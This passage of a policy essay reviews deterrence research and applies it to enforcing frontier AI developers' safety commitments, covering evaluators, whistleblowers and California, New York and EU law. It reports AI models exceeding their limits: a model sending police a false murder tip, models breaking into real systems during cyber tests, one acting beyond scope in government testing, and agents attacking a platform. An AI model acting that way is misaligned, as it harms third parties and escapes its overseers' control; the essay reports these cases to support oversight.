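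Studies with stricter designs also tended to find less deterrence. Simpson and colleagues could compare experiments with other studies in only two categories, both covering individuals, and the experiments showed weaker effects in both. Studies of punitive sanctions that controlled for other influences showed weaker effects than those that didn't. Effects were usually stronger in older studies than in newer ones, and in people's reports of their own behaviour than in official records. Some of the apparent deterrence in this literature probably comes from weak methods.

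### The 2016 reanalysis and the missing update

Four members of the team repeated the analysis with a narrower set of 80 effects from 58 studies in *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016). They found that regulatory policy was the only single type of measure that significantly deterred offending by companies, and even this result varied with the type of study and how the effect was measured. Combining several types of measure again had a significant effect on both individuals and companies. The team recommended consistent inspections with an educational or cooperative element.

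John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist whose own theory of regulation favours mixing persuasion with punishment, welcomed the result. He read it as evidence of "detection-driven deterrence" from inspections (*In Search of Donald Campbell*, 2016). This is the best support the pooled evidence offers for the certainty claim, but it applies to the certainty of detection, and Nagin limited the claim in the same way for street crime.

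The team later used the same project to argue that pooling studies is problematic when researchers disagree about what they are studying (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018, *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity*). Studies eligible for the Campbell review covered offences as varied as oil spills, insider trading, bribery and price-fixing cartels. An average across such different offences may not describe any of them, and it is even less likely to describe a skipped safety test.

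The pooled evidence is also old, since every study in the Campbell review dates from before 2012. Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson (2020), in *PROTOCOL*, registered an update that would cover studies from 2012 to 2018, and hoped to deliver it by August 2021. The update does not appear to have come out. A catalogue of evidence on the rule of law kept by 3ie, an organisation that promotes evaluations of development programmes, lists it as ongoing.

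*Corporate Crime Deterrence*, the 2021 handbook chapter, is the closest thing to a successor and draws heavily on the same body of work. It reports that fines seem to work only in the short term and only when they are very high, which challenges the view that certainty matters more than severity. It also reports that new laws against corporate crime had no effect by themselves, and that regulatory sanctions had "wildly inconsistent" effects on companies.

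### Inspections and fines in single industries

Averages across industries don't show the conditions under which a penalty worked, so studies of a single regulator enforcing a single set of rules are useful. The most encouraging is Shimshack and Ward's *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), which examined water pollution from American pulp and paper mills. In the year after a state's regulator fined a mill, the statewide violation rate fell by about two-thirds.

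Most of that drop came from mills that had not been fined. The effect on other plants in the state was almost as strong as on the fined plant. Shimshack and Ward attribute this to the regulator's reputation, as managers elsewhere learned that it was willing to impose fines. Researchers who look only at whether a punished company reforms will miss most of this benefit.

Violations were already rare before the two-thirds cut. Roughly 98% of plants were complying with their limits on suspended solids, the particles carried in wastewater, so a cut of that size would lower the share in violation from 2% to about 0.7%. A fine can evidently reduce violations in an industry that mostly complies, but this doesn't show whether it could do the same where violations are common.

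*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, 2012) is a stricter test of inspections, because it used a Californian programme that chose some workplaces for inspection at random. Inspectors usually go where things are worst, which makes it hard to compare inspected workplaces with others. The study compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%.

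The experiment cannot show why injuries fell. An inspection may make a manager fear a fine, but the inspector may also point out a hazard the manager had never noticed, such as an unguarded saw. If injuries fell because managers learned of such hazards, the probability of punishment had little to do with it.

More inspections do not always improve compliance much. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the rate of inspections at randomly chosen industrial plants. Those plants improved compliance only slightly, probably because the extra inspections were assigned at random, while the regulator's own inspectors had already been concentrating on the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections of plants the regulator chose cut pollution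 three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

The Gujarat case shows that a regulator can double the chance of an inspection without making punishment much more certain for serious offenders. Anyone who proposes more audits of AI companies therefore has to explain which breaches the audits would catch and what would happen once they were caught.

### What managers believed about their chances

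According to the theory, companies respond to the probability of punishment as they perceive it. The studies of mills and factories did not measure perceptions, but Braithwaite and Makkai did in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991). They interviewed the heads of 410 Australian nursing homes shortly after the federal government introduced 31 standards of care, following scandals in which residents lay for hours in soaked sheets. Each head estimated the chance that the authorities would find out about continuing breaches, the chance of each possible sanction, and how bad that sanction would be.

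Braithwaite and Makkai chose nursing homes because conditions there should have favored deterrence theory. The homes averaged about forty staff and had almost no middle management, and 76% of the heads agreed that they had the final say on most important decisions. The sanctions were few and clear, ranging from a $2,000 fine to the loss of all federal funding. The data on compliance were also unusually good. Inspection teams spent an average of 6.5 hours in each home, and separate raters agreed closely on the scores.

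Fear of sanctions explained almost none of the variation in the homes' compliance. For each home, Braithwaite and Makkai multiplied the perceived likelihood of sanctions by their perceived severity and added up the results, as deterrence theory prescribes. The total had a correlation of 0.02 with compliance as the heads of the homes reported it and −0.01 with compliance as inspectors scored it. Neither the perceived severity of sanctions nor their perceived likelihood had an effect on its own. Deterrence worked no better in homes run for profit, with heads who owned the business, or with heads who had a calculating temperament.

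The only belief that predicted compliance was the perceived chance that the *state* government would detect breaches, which had correlations of 0.09 and 0.10 with the two measures of compliance. This is weak evidence that certainty of detection matters. The standards were federal and federal inspectors did most of the checking, yet the perceived chance of federal detection did not predict compliance. Braithwaite and Makkai also reported 34 correlations in this set, and chance alone would produce about two significant ones.

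The result did hold in most of the regressions that controlled for the type of home and residents. *The Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1994), a follow-up that used inspections between 1988 and 1990, partly confirmed that managers who thought detection likely ran more compliant homes. The effect is probably real, but weak.

The interviews suggest one reason why. Some heads, though experienced professionals talking about their own regulator, found the probabilities hard to estimate and told the interviewers they were "just guessing". If they had no firm idea of the probabilities, a modest change in the true figures could hardly have affected what they did.

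### Certainty and severity compared directly

None of these studies compares certainty and severity on equal terms. Laboratory experiments can, because the researcher can vary the odds of a fine and its size separately. *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Earnhart and Friesen, 2014) reports that such experiments, including one Lana Friesen published in 2012, have tended to find that severity deters more. Data on ordinary crime tend to show that certainty deters more.

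The disagreement makes sense if people outside experiments have trouble judging probabilities. A burglar, for example, has to guess the chance of being caught. A participant in an experiment usually knows the exact chance of a fine and can weigh it properly, much like the risk-averse offender in Becker's model, whom severity deters more than certainty. Companies are somewhere in between, because they employ people to estimate risks, but those people may have very few past cases to go on.

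Dietrich Earnhart and Friesen then made what they describe as the first systematic comparison of certainty and severity for environmental rules. They used about 23,000 monthly observations of wastewater from 406 large American chemical plants between 1996 and 2001. For each month, they divided the suspended solids each plant discharged by the amount its permit allowed. They measured certainty by how often federal authorities imposed penalties, and severity by how large those penalties were. Many earlier studies had used the total value of fines, which mixes the two.

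The researchers measured enforcement in three ways. With two of the measures, neither certainty nor severity made a detectable difference. The third, which they had expected to be the best, produced significant results. The finding warrants a little caution because it appears with only one of the three measures, even if the researchers had good reasons for preferring that one.

In that model, certainty and severity reinforced each other. One would expect this from multiplying the two together, since a higher chance of a fine raises the expected penalty more when the fine is large. When penalties were both frequent and large, increasing either reduced pollution, and increasing certainty reduced it more. This is the strongest direct evidence that certainty matters more than severity for companies.

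When penalties were rare and small, increases in either their frequency or their size tended to go with *more* pollution. Earnhart and Friesen explain this as crowding out. A manager may obey a rule partly out of a sense of duty (intrinsic motivation), and enforcement can weaken that feeling. A large penalty creates enough fear to more than make up for the loss, but a small one may not. They also suggest that when a regulator penalises another plant lightly, managers may conclude that the threat to their own has passed.

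Most plants in the sample were in the weak-enforcement range. Earnhart and Friesen calculated how a plant would respond to penalties on *other* plants under the conditions it faced. More frequent penalties went with significantly more pollution in 70% of observations and significantly less in only 10%. Larger penalties went with significantly less pollution in 31% of observations and never with significantly more. Judged by penalties on others, severity therefore had a better record than certainty under the enforcement most plants faced. The reverse was true under stricter enforcement, which few plants experienced.

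Penalties on the plant itself were less effective. More frequent penalties made no significant difference in 99% of observations, and larger ones were associated with more pollution in almost all of them. This is hard to reconcile with any simple theory of deterrence, and it may partly reflect how seldom any single plant was penalised. The average plant also discharged 68.5% less than its permit allowed, so the study is mostly about how far below the limit plants stayed, and only occasionally about breaches.

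### What carries over to a few very rich AI companies

The studies come from industries with thousands of sites, settled rules and offences that inspectors can count. Frontier AI has a handful of developers, rules that the developers mostly write themselves, and few precedents. Some findings should apply to frontier AI better than others.

A fine on one AI company may well deter the others too. Paper mills learned from fines on other mills in the same state, and the few frontier AI developers watch one another closely. A single credible penalty could therefore change how every developer sees its regulator. But if the first case ends in a token fine, every developer will learn from that too, and evidence from the chemical plants suggests that frequent small penalties might be worse than none.

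The biggest difference between a paper mill and an AI company is the money at stake. A mill that exceeds its permit saves some treatment costs, whereas an AI company that skips a month of testing may gain a lead over its rivals. The 2021 handbook chapter found that fines work only when they are very high. This applies especially to companies this rich, because even a fine that is certain to be imposed fails to deter when it is smaller than the gain.

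The evidence that detection deters companies is most useful for routine breaches, such as late safety reports, missing evaluations and unpublished frameworks. The duties involved resemble the monthly discharge reports that chemical plants must file. They come up regularly, an outsider can check compliance against a date or a document, and a regulator can build a reputation by punishing violations. A decision to release a model despite signs that it could help someone build a weapon is rare and has enormous stakes, and no study of inspections covers anything like it.

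It is also hard to tell whether enforcement against AI companies has worked. Levine and colleagues could count injuries, and Shimshack and Ward could count violations of pollution limits. But the worst harms that AI safety commitments are meant to prevent have not happened, so nobody can observe whether penalties are making them less likely. Braithwaite argues that policymakers want safety law to reduce deaths and injuries, and that compliance matters mainly as a means to that. With AI, they would have to judge enforcement by compliance, and assume that a company that runs its promised tests is safer than one that doesn't.

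The second premise therefore doesn't hold as a general rule about companies. Finding breaches has a somewhat better record than punishing them harder, but the evidence is patchy, and the one direct comparison in the field favours certainty only where penalties are already substantial. Campaigners need only a narrower claim that fits this evidence: a higher chance of being caught deters a company when the consequences are large enough to matter to it. For a frontier developer, the penalty therefore needs to be large enough before anyone spends heavily on inspectors.

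## Who can find out that a commitment has been broken

A company is punished for breaking a commitment only if someone notices the breach, someone with power over the company acts on it, and the action leads to a penalty. If the commitment is loosely worded, someone must also prove that the company's conduct contradicts the text before anyone can act. The probability of punishment is the product of the probabilities of these four steps, each conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

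As an invented example, suppose outsiders notice half of all breaches and can prove half of those they notice. Suppose also that an enforcer acts on 40% of the proven cases, and half of its actions end in a penalty. Each step succeeds at least 40% of the time, but only 5% of breaches are penalized (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5). At those odds, only a penalty above $2 billion would deter an early release worth $100 million.

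Doubling any one of the four probabilities doubles the result. Certainty rises to 10% if outsiders notice every breach, or if the enforcer acts on 80% of proven cases instead of 40%. Reformers should therefore look for the probability that is easiest to double, though one already at 80% has little room to rise. If no enforcer will act, better detection produces no fines. Raising one probability can also lower another, since a regulator with ten lawyers that receives twice as many good complaints may pursue a smaller share of them.

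Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI companies. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2024) estimates the first one for accounting fraud, using the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, and everyone examined them more closely than other companies. If those clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, the extra frauds found among them would normally have stayed hidden. The paper estimates that only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times. The true share may be lower, because even the closer scrutiny probably missed some.

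Those were large listed companies with compulsory audits, a federal regulator and short sellers hoping to profit from bad news. Outsiders are unlikely to catch a larger share of skipped safety tests, which don't cause discrepancies in a company's accounts.

### Reading the company's own documents

Most of the known breaches came to light because the company published the evidence. xAI published both its limit on lying and the score that exceeded it. OpenAI published the evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. It had classed the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, which should have triggered its framework's safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). According to Gallagher, OpenAI wrote in the introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards", then conceded on page 29 that its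 measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

To catch this, someone had to read to page 29 and compare the text with the framework. The Midas Project routinely makes such comparisons and keeps a public tracker of changes and suspected violations. Proving the breach was harder because OpenAI maintained that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to evaluate. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was unambiguous. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released.

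If document comparison gets a company into trouble over a published score, the company has a reason not to publish the next one. California's SB 53 limits this problem by requiring a transparency report with each new model, though developers may redact it to protect trade secrets or security. Wang and colleagues suggest that commitments should also require a progress report, for instance six months after signing, on what the company did about each promise. Failing to report would then be a breach that anyone could see.

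### Lapses the company has missed

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. During an automated exercise in which it made up tasks for itself on randomly chosen web pages, it filled in a form on a police site as though it might have information. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

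The police had not noticed the false tip from Anthropic's Claude, though victims of a broken commitment are often the first to complain. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip from Anthropic and then found it in their records, marked as spam. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, did detect an attack by OpenAI's agents and reported it to OpenAI, but security staff look for break-ins, whereas a false tip from a machine looks much like one from a person.

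The tip also probably didn't break any commitment. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but it said "the instructions did not rule out form submissions", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The tip doesn't seem to be a critical safety incident that SB 53 obliges companies to report either, since the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk, according to a summary by Regulatory Oversight, a law-firm blog. Even perfect detection would therefore have given an enforcer little evidence of a violation.

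Other lapses went unnoticed for longer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's 186-page document of the same name, highlights an eleven-month gap that Anthropic had not noticed earlier in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests. The gap concerned chemical and biological weapons, which are among the main dangers safety frameworks are meant to control.

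An outsider's request for files sometimes leads a company to find an incident it had missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. The search skipped some transcripts and so missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff came across the skipped transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

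A penalty can't deter a company from a lapse it doesn't know about. At best, it can make the company search harder for lapses. But if an enforcer punishes only the incidents a company finds, the company is better off not looking. Penalties for slow discovery or late notification, which the Philadelphia police complained of, would avoid this problem.

### What outside evaluators have found

Evaluators with access to a company can see information that isn't in its public documents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents running inside the companies. METR's reviews of Anthropic provide the most detailed public evidence of what evaluators can learn from such access.

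In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

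The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was harsher. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk from misaligned models had been low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the evidence available to public readers suggested.

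The clearest case of an outsider finding a gap between a company's public and private accounts came in November. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 in the private version and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

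That comes close to catching a breach but doesn't prove one. If a company's best guess is slightly less than two, it is telling the truth when it says "less than two", and METR said only that a crossing was plausible. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

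The public can't easily check METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the November review, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to reveal where redactions mattered, but it said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". The terms of the separate October review allowed Anthropic to veto publication altogether, but it redacted nothing.

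Government evaluators are another source of information. In August, the UK AI Security Institute published a report on its tests in which Claude Mythos 5 acted outside the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. This happened in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, so the report exposed a weakness in the institute's procedures as well as in the model.

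This scrutiny falls mostly on companies that invite it. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in its risk assessments, but not xAI or any Chinese developer. If bad findings lead to penalties and refusing access does not, the most open companies will be the most likely to be punished when they break a commitment.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's. They now work in its offices with company equipment, though Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few people, close social ties to AI company staff, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges the social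 ties and says it shares a research centre with some AI lab employees.

Another experiment in Gujarat shows how much such arrangements can matter. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, who also ran the inspection trial, reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Industrial plants had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator, and each plant chose and paid its own. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates. When the researchers sent independent teams to measure again, they found that 59% did.

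The researchers randomly chose a group of plants, assigned auditors to them at random, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. They also had technicians repeat some of the readings, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Because these changes were made together, the experiment cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements.

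METR has published criticism of Anthropic, whereas the old Gujarat auditors found nearly everyone compliant. But METR also accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion in May, October and November. That may be because the risk really was low, or because an evaluator that depends on a company's invitation is reluctant to go further. In Gujarat, a second team with its own instruments could check whether the auditors were right, but nobody with METR's access has yet checked its work.

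Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, and it named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. However, Anthropic still chooses its evaluators. A bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026 proposes audits of frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Its drafters can learn from Gujarat that how auditors are chosen and checked may matter as much as whether an audit takes place. Gallagher adds that even an honest audit achieves little if the auditor applies a weak standard written by the company.

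### Staff who know

Employees don't need anyone's permission to see that a test was skipped. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced how frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17%, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator responsible for catching such frauds.

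In 82% of the cases where the name of the employee who spoke up was known, that person reported being fired, leaving under pressure or having their duties significantly changed. Financial rewards made a difference. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of what it recovers, employees brought 41% of cases to light, compared with 14% in other industries.

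AI staff have run similar risks. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million of equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Ordinary whistleblower laws did little to help people in his position, because they protect reports of illegal conduct and the risks that worried AI staff were not illegal.

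SB 53 partly closes this gap by requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks, so staff can now report a breach of a framework as a violation of the law. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) explains that developers may not stop covered employees from disclosing a violation or a danger to public health or safety, and must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. From 2027, the state attorney general will publish an annual summary of these reports in anonymised, aggregated form.

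The protection is narrow. It applies to "covered" employees, whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who discovers a skipped test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The Act protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with power to act, but not reports to journalists, watchdogs or evaluators. Regulatory Oversight notes that an employee who sues can win only a court order and legal fees, with no reward like those that brought health-care fraud to light.

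OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026, and the dispute that followed shows why the list of recipients matters. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the researchers allege that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes their open letter, in which they warned that the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Whichever account is right, employees who see colleagues lose their jobs over contact with an outside safety group will probably be slower to contact one.

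Federal whistleblower protection was still a proposal in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to strengthen the bills before it. The best known is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would cover reports of serious dangers to public safety even where no law had been broken, so it would protect people who report a broken voluntary promise if the danger was serious enough. It would also offer reinstatement and double back pay.

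### Paying companies to confess

Price-fixing cartels are at least as secretive as AI companies, and competition authorities have made some progress in detecting them by rewarding confession. Since 1993, the first member of a cartel to confess to the US Justice Department has been able to escape criminal prosecution, along with its cooperating employees. Companies that confess later do not get this immunity, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. Applications for immunity rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

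Nathan Miller tested the effect in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009). Discoveries of cartels jumped after the leniency policy changed and then fell below their earlier level, as one would expect if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. He estimated that the change raised the detection rate by 62% and cut the rate at which cartels formed by 59%. These figures depend on his model of how cartels behave, since nobody can count undetected cartels.

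The method is harder to apply to AI companies. A cartel member has partners who might confess first, but an AI company can skip a safety test on its own. An enforcer could still offer a discount for self-reporting, but it would have to be very large. If the chance of punishment is 5%, a company that stays silent expects to pay 5% of the penalty on average, so confessing saves it money only if the discount exceeds 95%. Protecting employees and contractors who might report first would make the discount more effective, because a company that stayed silent would be more likely to be punished.

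### Secrets with a good reason behind them

One objection to more disclosure is that much safety information ought to stay secret. If a company announced that its weapons filter was broken, people would know when to try asking for weapons help. Anthropic says this is why it brings in evaluators instead of publishing everything, and adds that some information is commercially sensitive. Its defence of the November redactions is also partly convincing, at least for people who worry about AI research speeding up, because publishing how a company sped up its research could help others do the same.

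But these reasons for keeping information from the public don't rule out showing it to an inspector who will keep it confidential. A company that decides for itself what is sensitive can also use them to withhold whatever would embarrass it. METR's November terms partly address this problem, since readers at least learn when a redaction mattered to the conclusion. Letting an outsider overrule unjustified redactions would address it better.

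Each additional inspector is also another place from which secrets can leak. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March. It also disclosed that attackers probed its systems in May, and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. The risk of leaks is a reason to use few evaluators, which limits how far anyone can copy Gujarat's random assignment from a large pool.

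Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Bank supervisors routinely read confidential files without publishing them, so secrecy need not prevent oversight. The law also prevents a bank from removing its supervisors and lets them order it to change its practices. METR's staff, by contrast, work at Anthropic by invitation and can report a breach but not stop it.

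## Laws that bind companies to their published safety plans, and how they have been enforced

Outside evaluators can publish evidence that a company broke a safety promise. A court can fine the company or order it to change, but only if breaking the promise is against the law. New AI laws in California, New York and the European Union make it illegal in different ways. Much older laws against deceiving the public also cover safety promises, as they do any other claim a business makes. So far, American officials have relied on the older laws.

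### What California's law requires

Under California Senate Bill 53 (2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The words "comply with" make an otherwise voluntary plan legally binding. A company that skips a test it promised in its framework breaks the law even if nobody is harmed, so the state can act without waiting for a disaster or estimating how much damage the lapse might have done.

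The law lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including the capability levels at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards for those levels, the security of unreleased weights, and the dangers of models used only internally. The law doesn't tell the company what to decide on any of them. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini (2026) in an interview for *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. A company with a strict, specific framework therefore runs a greater legal risk than one with a lax, vague framework.

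The company must also disclose information that the state can check the framework against. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of the risk assessments it did under its framework and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

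The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about the company's compliance with its framework. It makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but has no such exception for failing to follow the framework.

These duties apply in full only to a developer that, together with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year and has used or plans to use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. A company that learned to build equally capable models with less computing could keep them outside the law's scope. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions.

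Legislators weakened the bill before it passed. They lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith exception, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. They also removed a requirement for independent safety audits, according to Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025), in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. The final law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state attorney general can sue for them.

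According to Ziosi (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, the law lets companies design their own safeguards because they hold most of the technical expertise, and it gives government bodies the means to check companies' claims. Ziosi also treats the law as a way to gather evidence for better rules later. That is a reasonable purpose for a first law in a fast-moving field, but a law can achieve it without deterring companies from breaking their commitments.

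### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The state attorney general will be able to sue developers that fail to file required reports or that make false statements. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes a law on the same themes that Illinois has since enacted.

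Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents. A provider can show that it meets these duties by signing the code of practice, which calls for a safety framework. A signatory that ignores its framework loses its easiest proof of compliance and may be in breach of the Act itself. A provider that never signs has to prove by other means that it meets the same duties.

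The European Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. It gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their providers on 2 August 2026, The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing it information or access to a model, which reduces the advantage of withholding them.

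### How large the fines are

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, had revenue of about $400 billion that year. Both figures have probably grown since, which would make the American percentages below slightly too high.

| Law | Enforcer | In force | Maximum fine | Share of $20 billion | Share of $400 billion |
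|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California attorney general | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | 0.005% | 0.00025% |
| RAISE Act | New York attorney general | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.005%, then 0.015% | 0.00025%, then 0.00075% |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% ($600 million) | 3% ($12 billion) |

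A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million, the maximum fine under SB 53, about every 26 minutes. Even the smallest company that SB 53 fully covers, with revenue just over $500 million, would lose less than 0.2% of a year's revenue to one such fine.

California's maximum penalty applies to each violation, and the law doesn't say how to count violations. A court might treat one bad release as a single violation, or count each missing test separately. Even with separate counting, the state would need to prove a hundred violations, and win the maximum for each, to take back the $100 million that an early release might be worth. For the same release, a company facing the full European fine of $600 million would lose money, on average, if its chance of paying exceeded one in six.

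The American fines are therefore so small that making them more certain would not achieve much on its own. They may deter lapses that save a company very little, such as publishing a report late. A company found to have broken a safety law could also lose customers or staff, whatever the size of the fine.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

SB 53 had been in force for about six weeks when the Midas Project complained about GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, so the group could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law as well as a promise. OpenAI argued that its framework was ambiguously worded and did not require the missing safeguards for a model that couldn't work alone for long.

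An OpenAI spokesperson said the model had been through the company's full testing and governance process (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). According to the spokesperson, the model had not shown in proxy tests that it could work autonomously for long periods, and internal experts, including OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't be sure, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also said that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

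The complaint depends on the meaning of a document that the defendant wrote. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but when a law imposes a penalty, they often give the accused the benefit of the doubt. SB 53 doesn't specify which approach applies to a safety framework. If the developer gets the benefit of the doubt, it could use any vague sentence in its framework as a defence.

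A court ruling would have settled this for every developer, but no court has ruled. The attorney general's office said in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Ten months later, it has announced no action over the model. It may have looked into the complaint and accepted OpenAI's reading, but other companies can't learn from that decision unless the office announces it.

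### The missing risk tiers

The second complaint, in September 2026, depends much less on interpretation. In May, OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties. It kept its older Preparedness Framework as the basis for its internal practice, much as Anthropic keeps a separate compliance document. Forlini reports that the new framework commits OpenAI to assess each new model in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The model gets a risk tier from one to three in each category, and the tier determines which safeguards OpenAI must apply.

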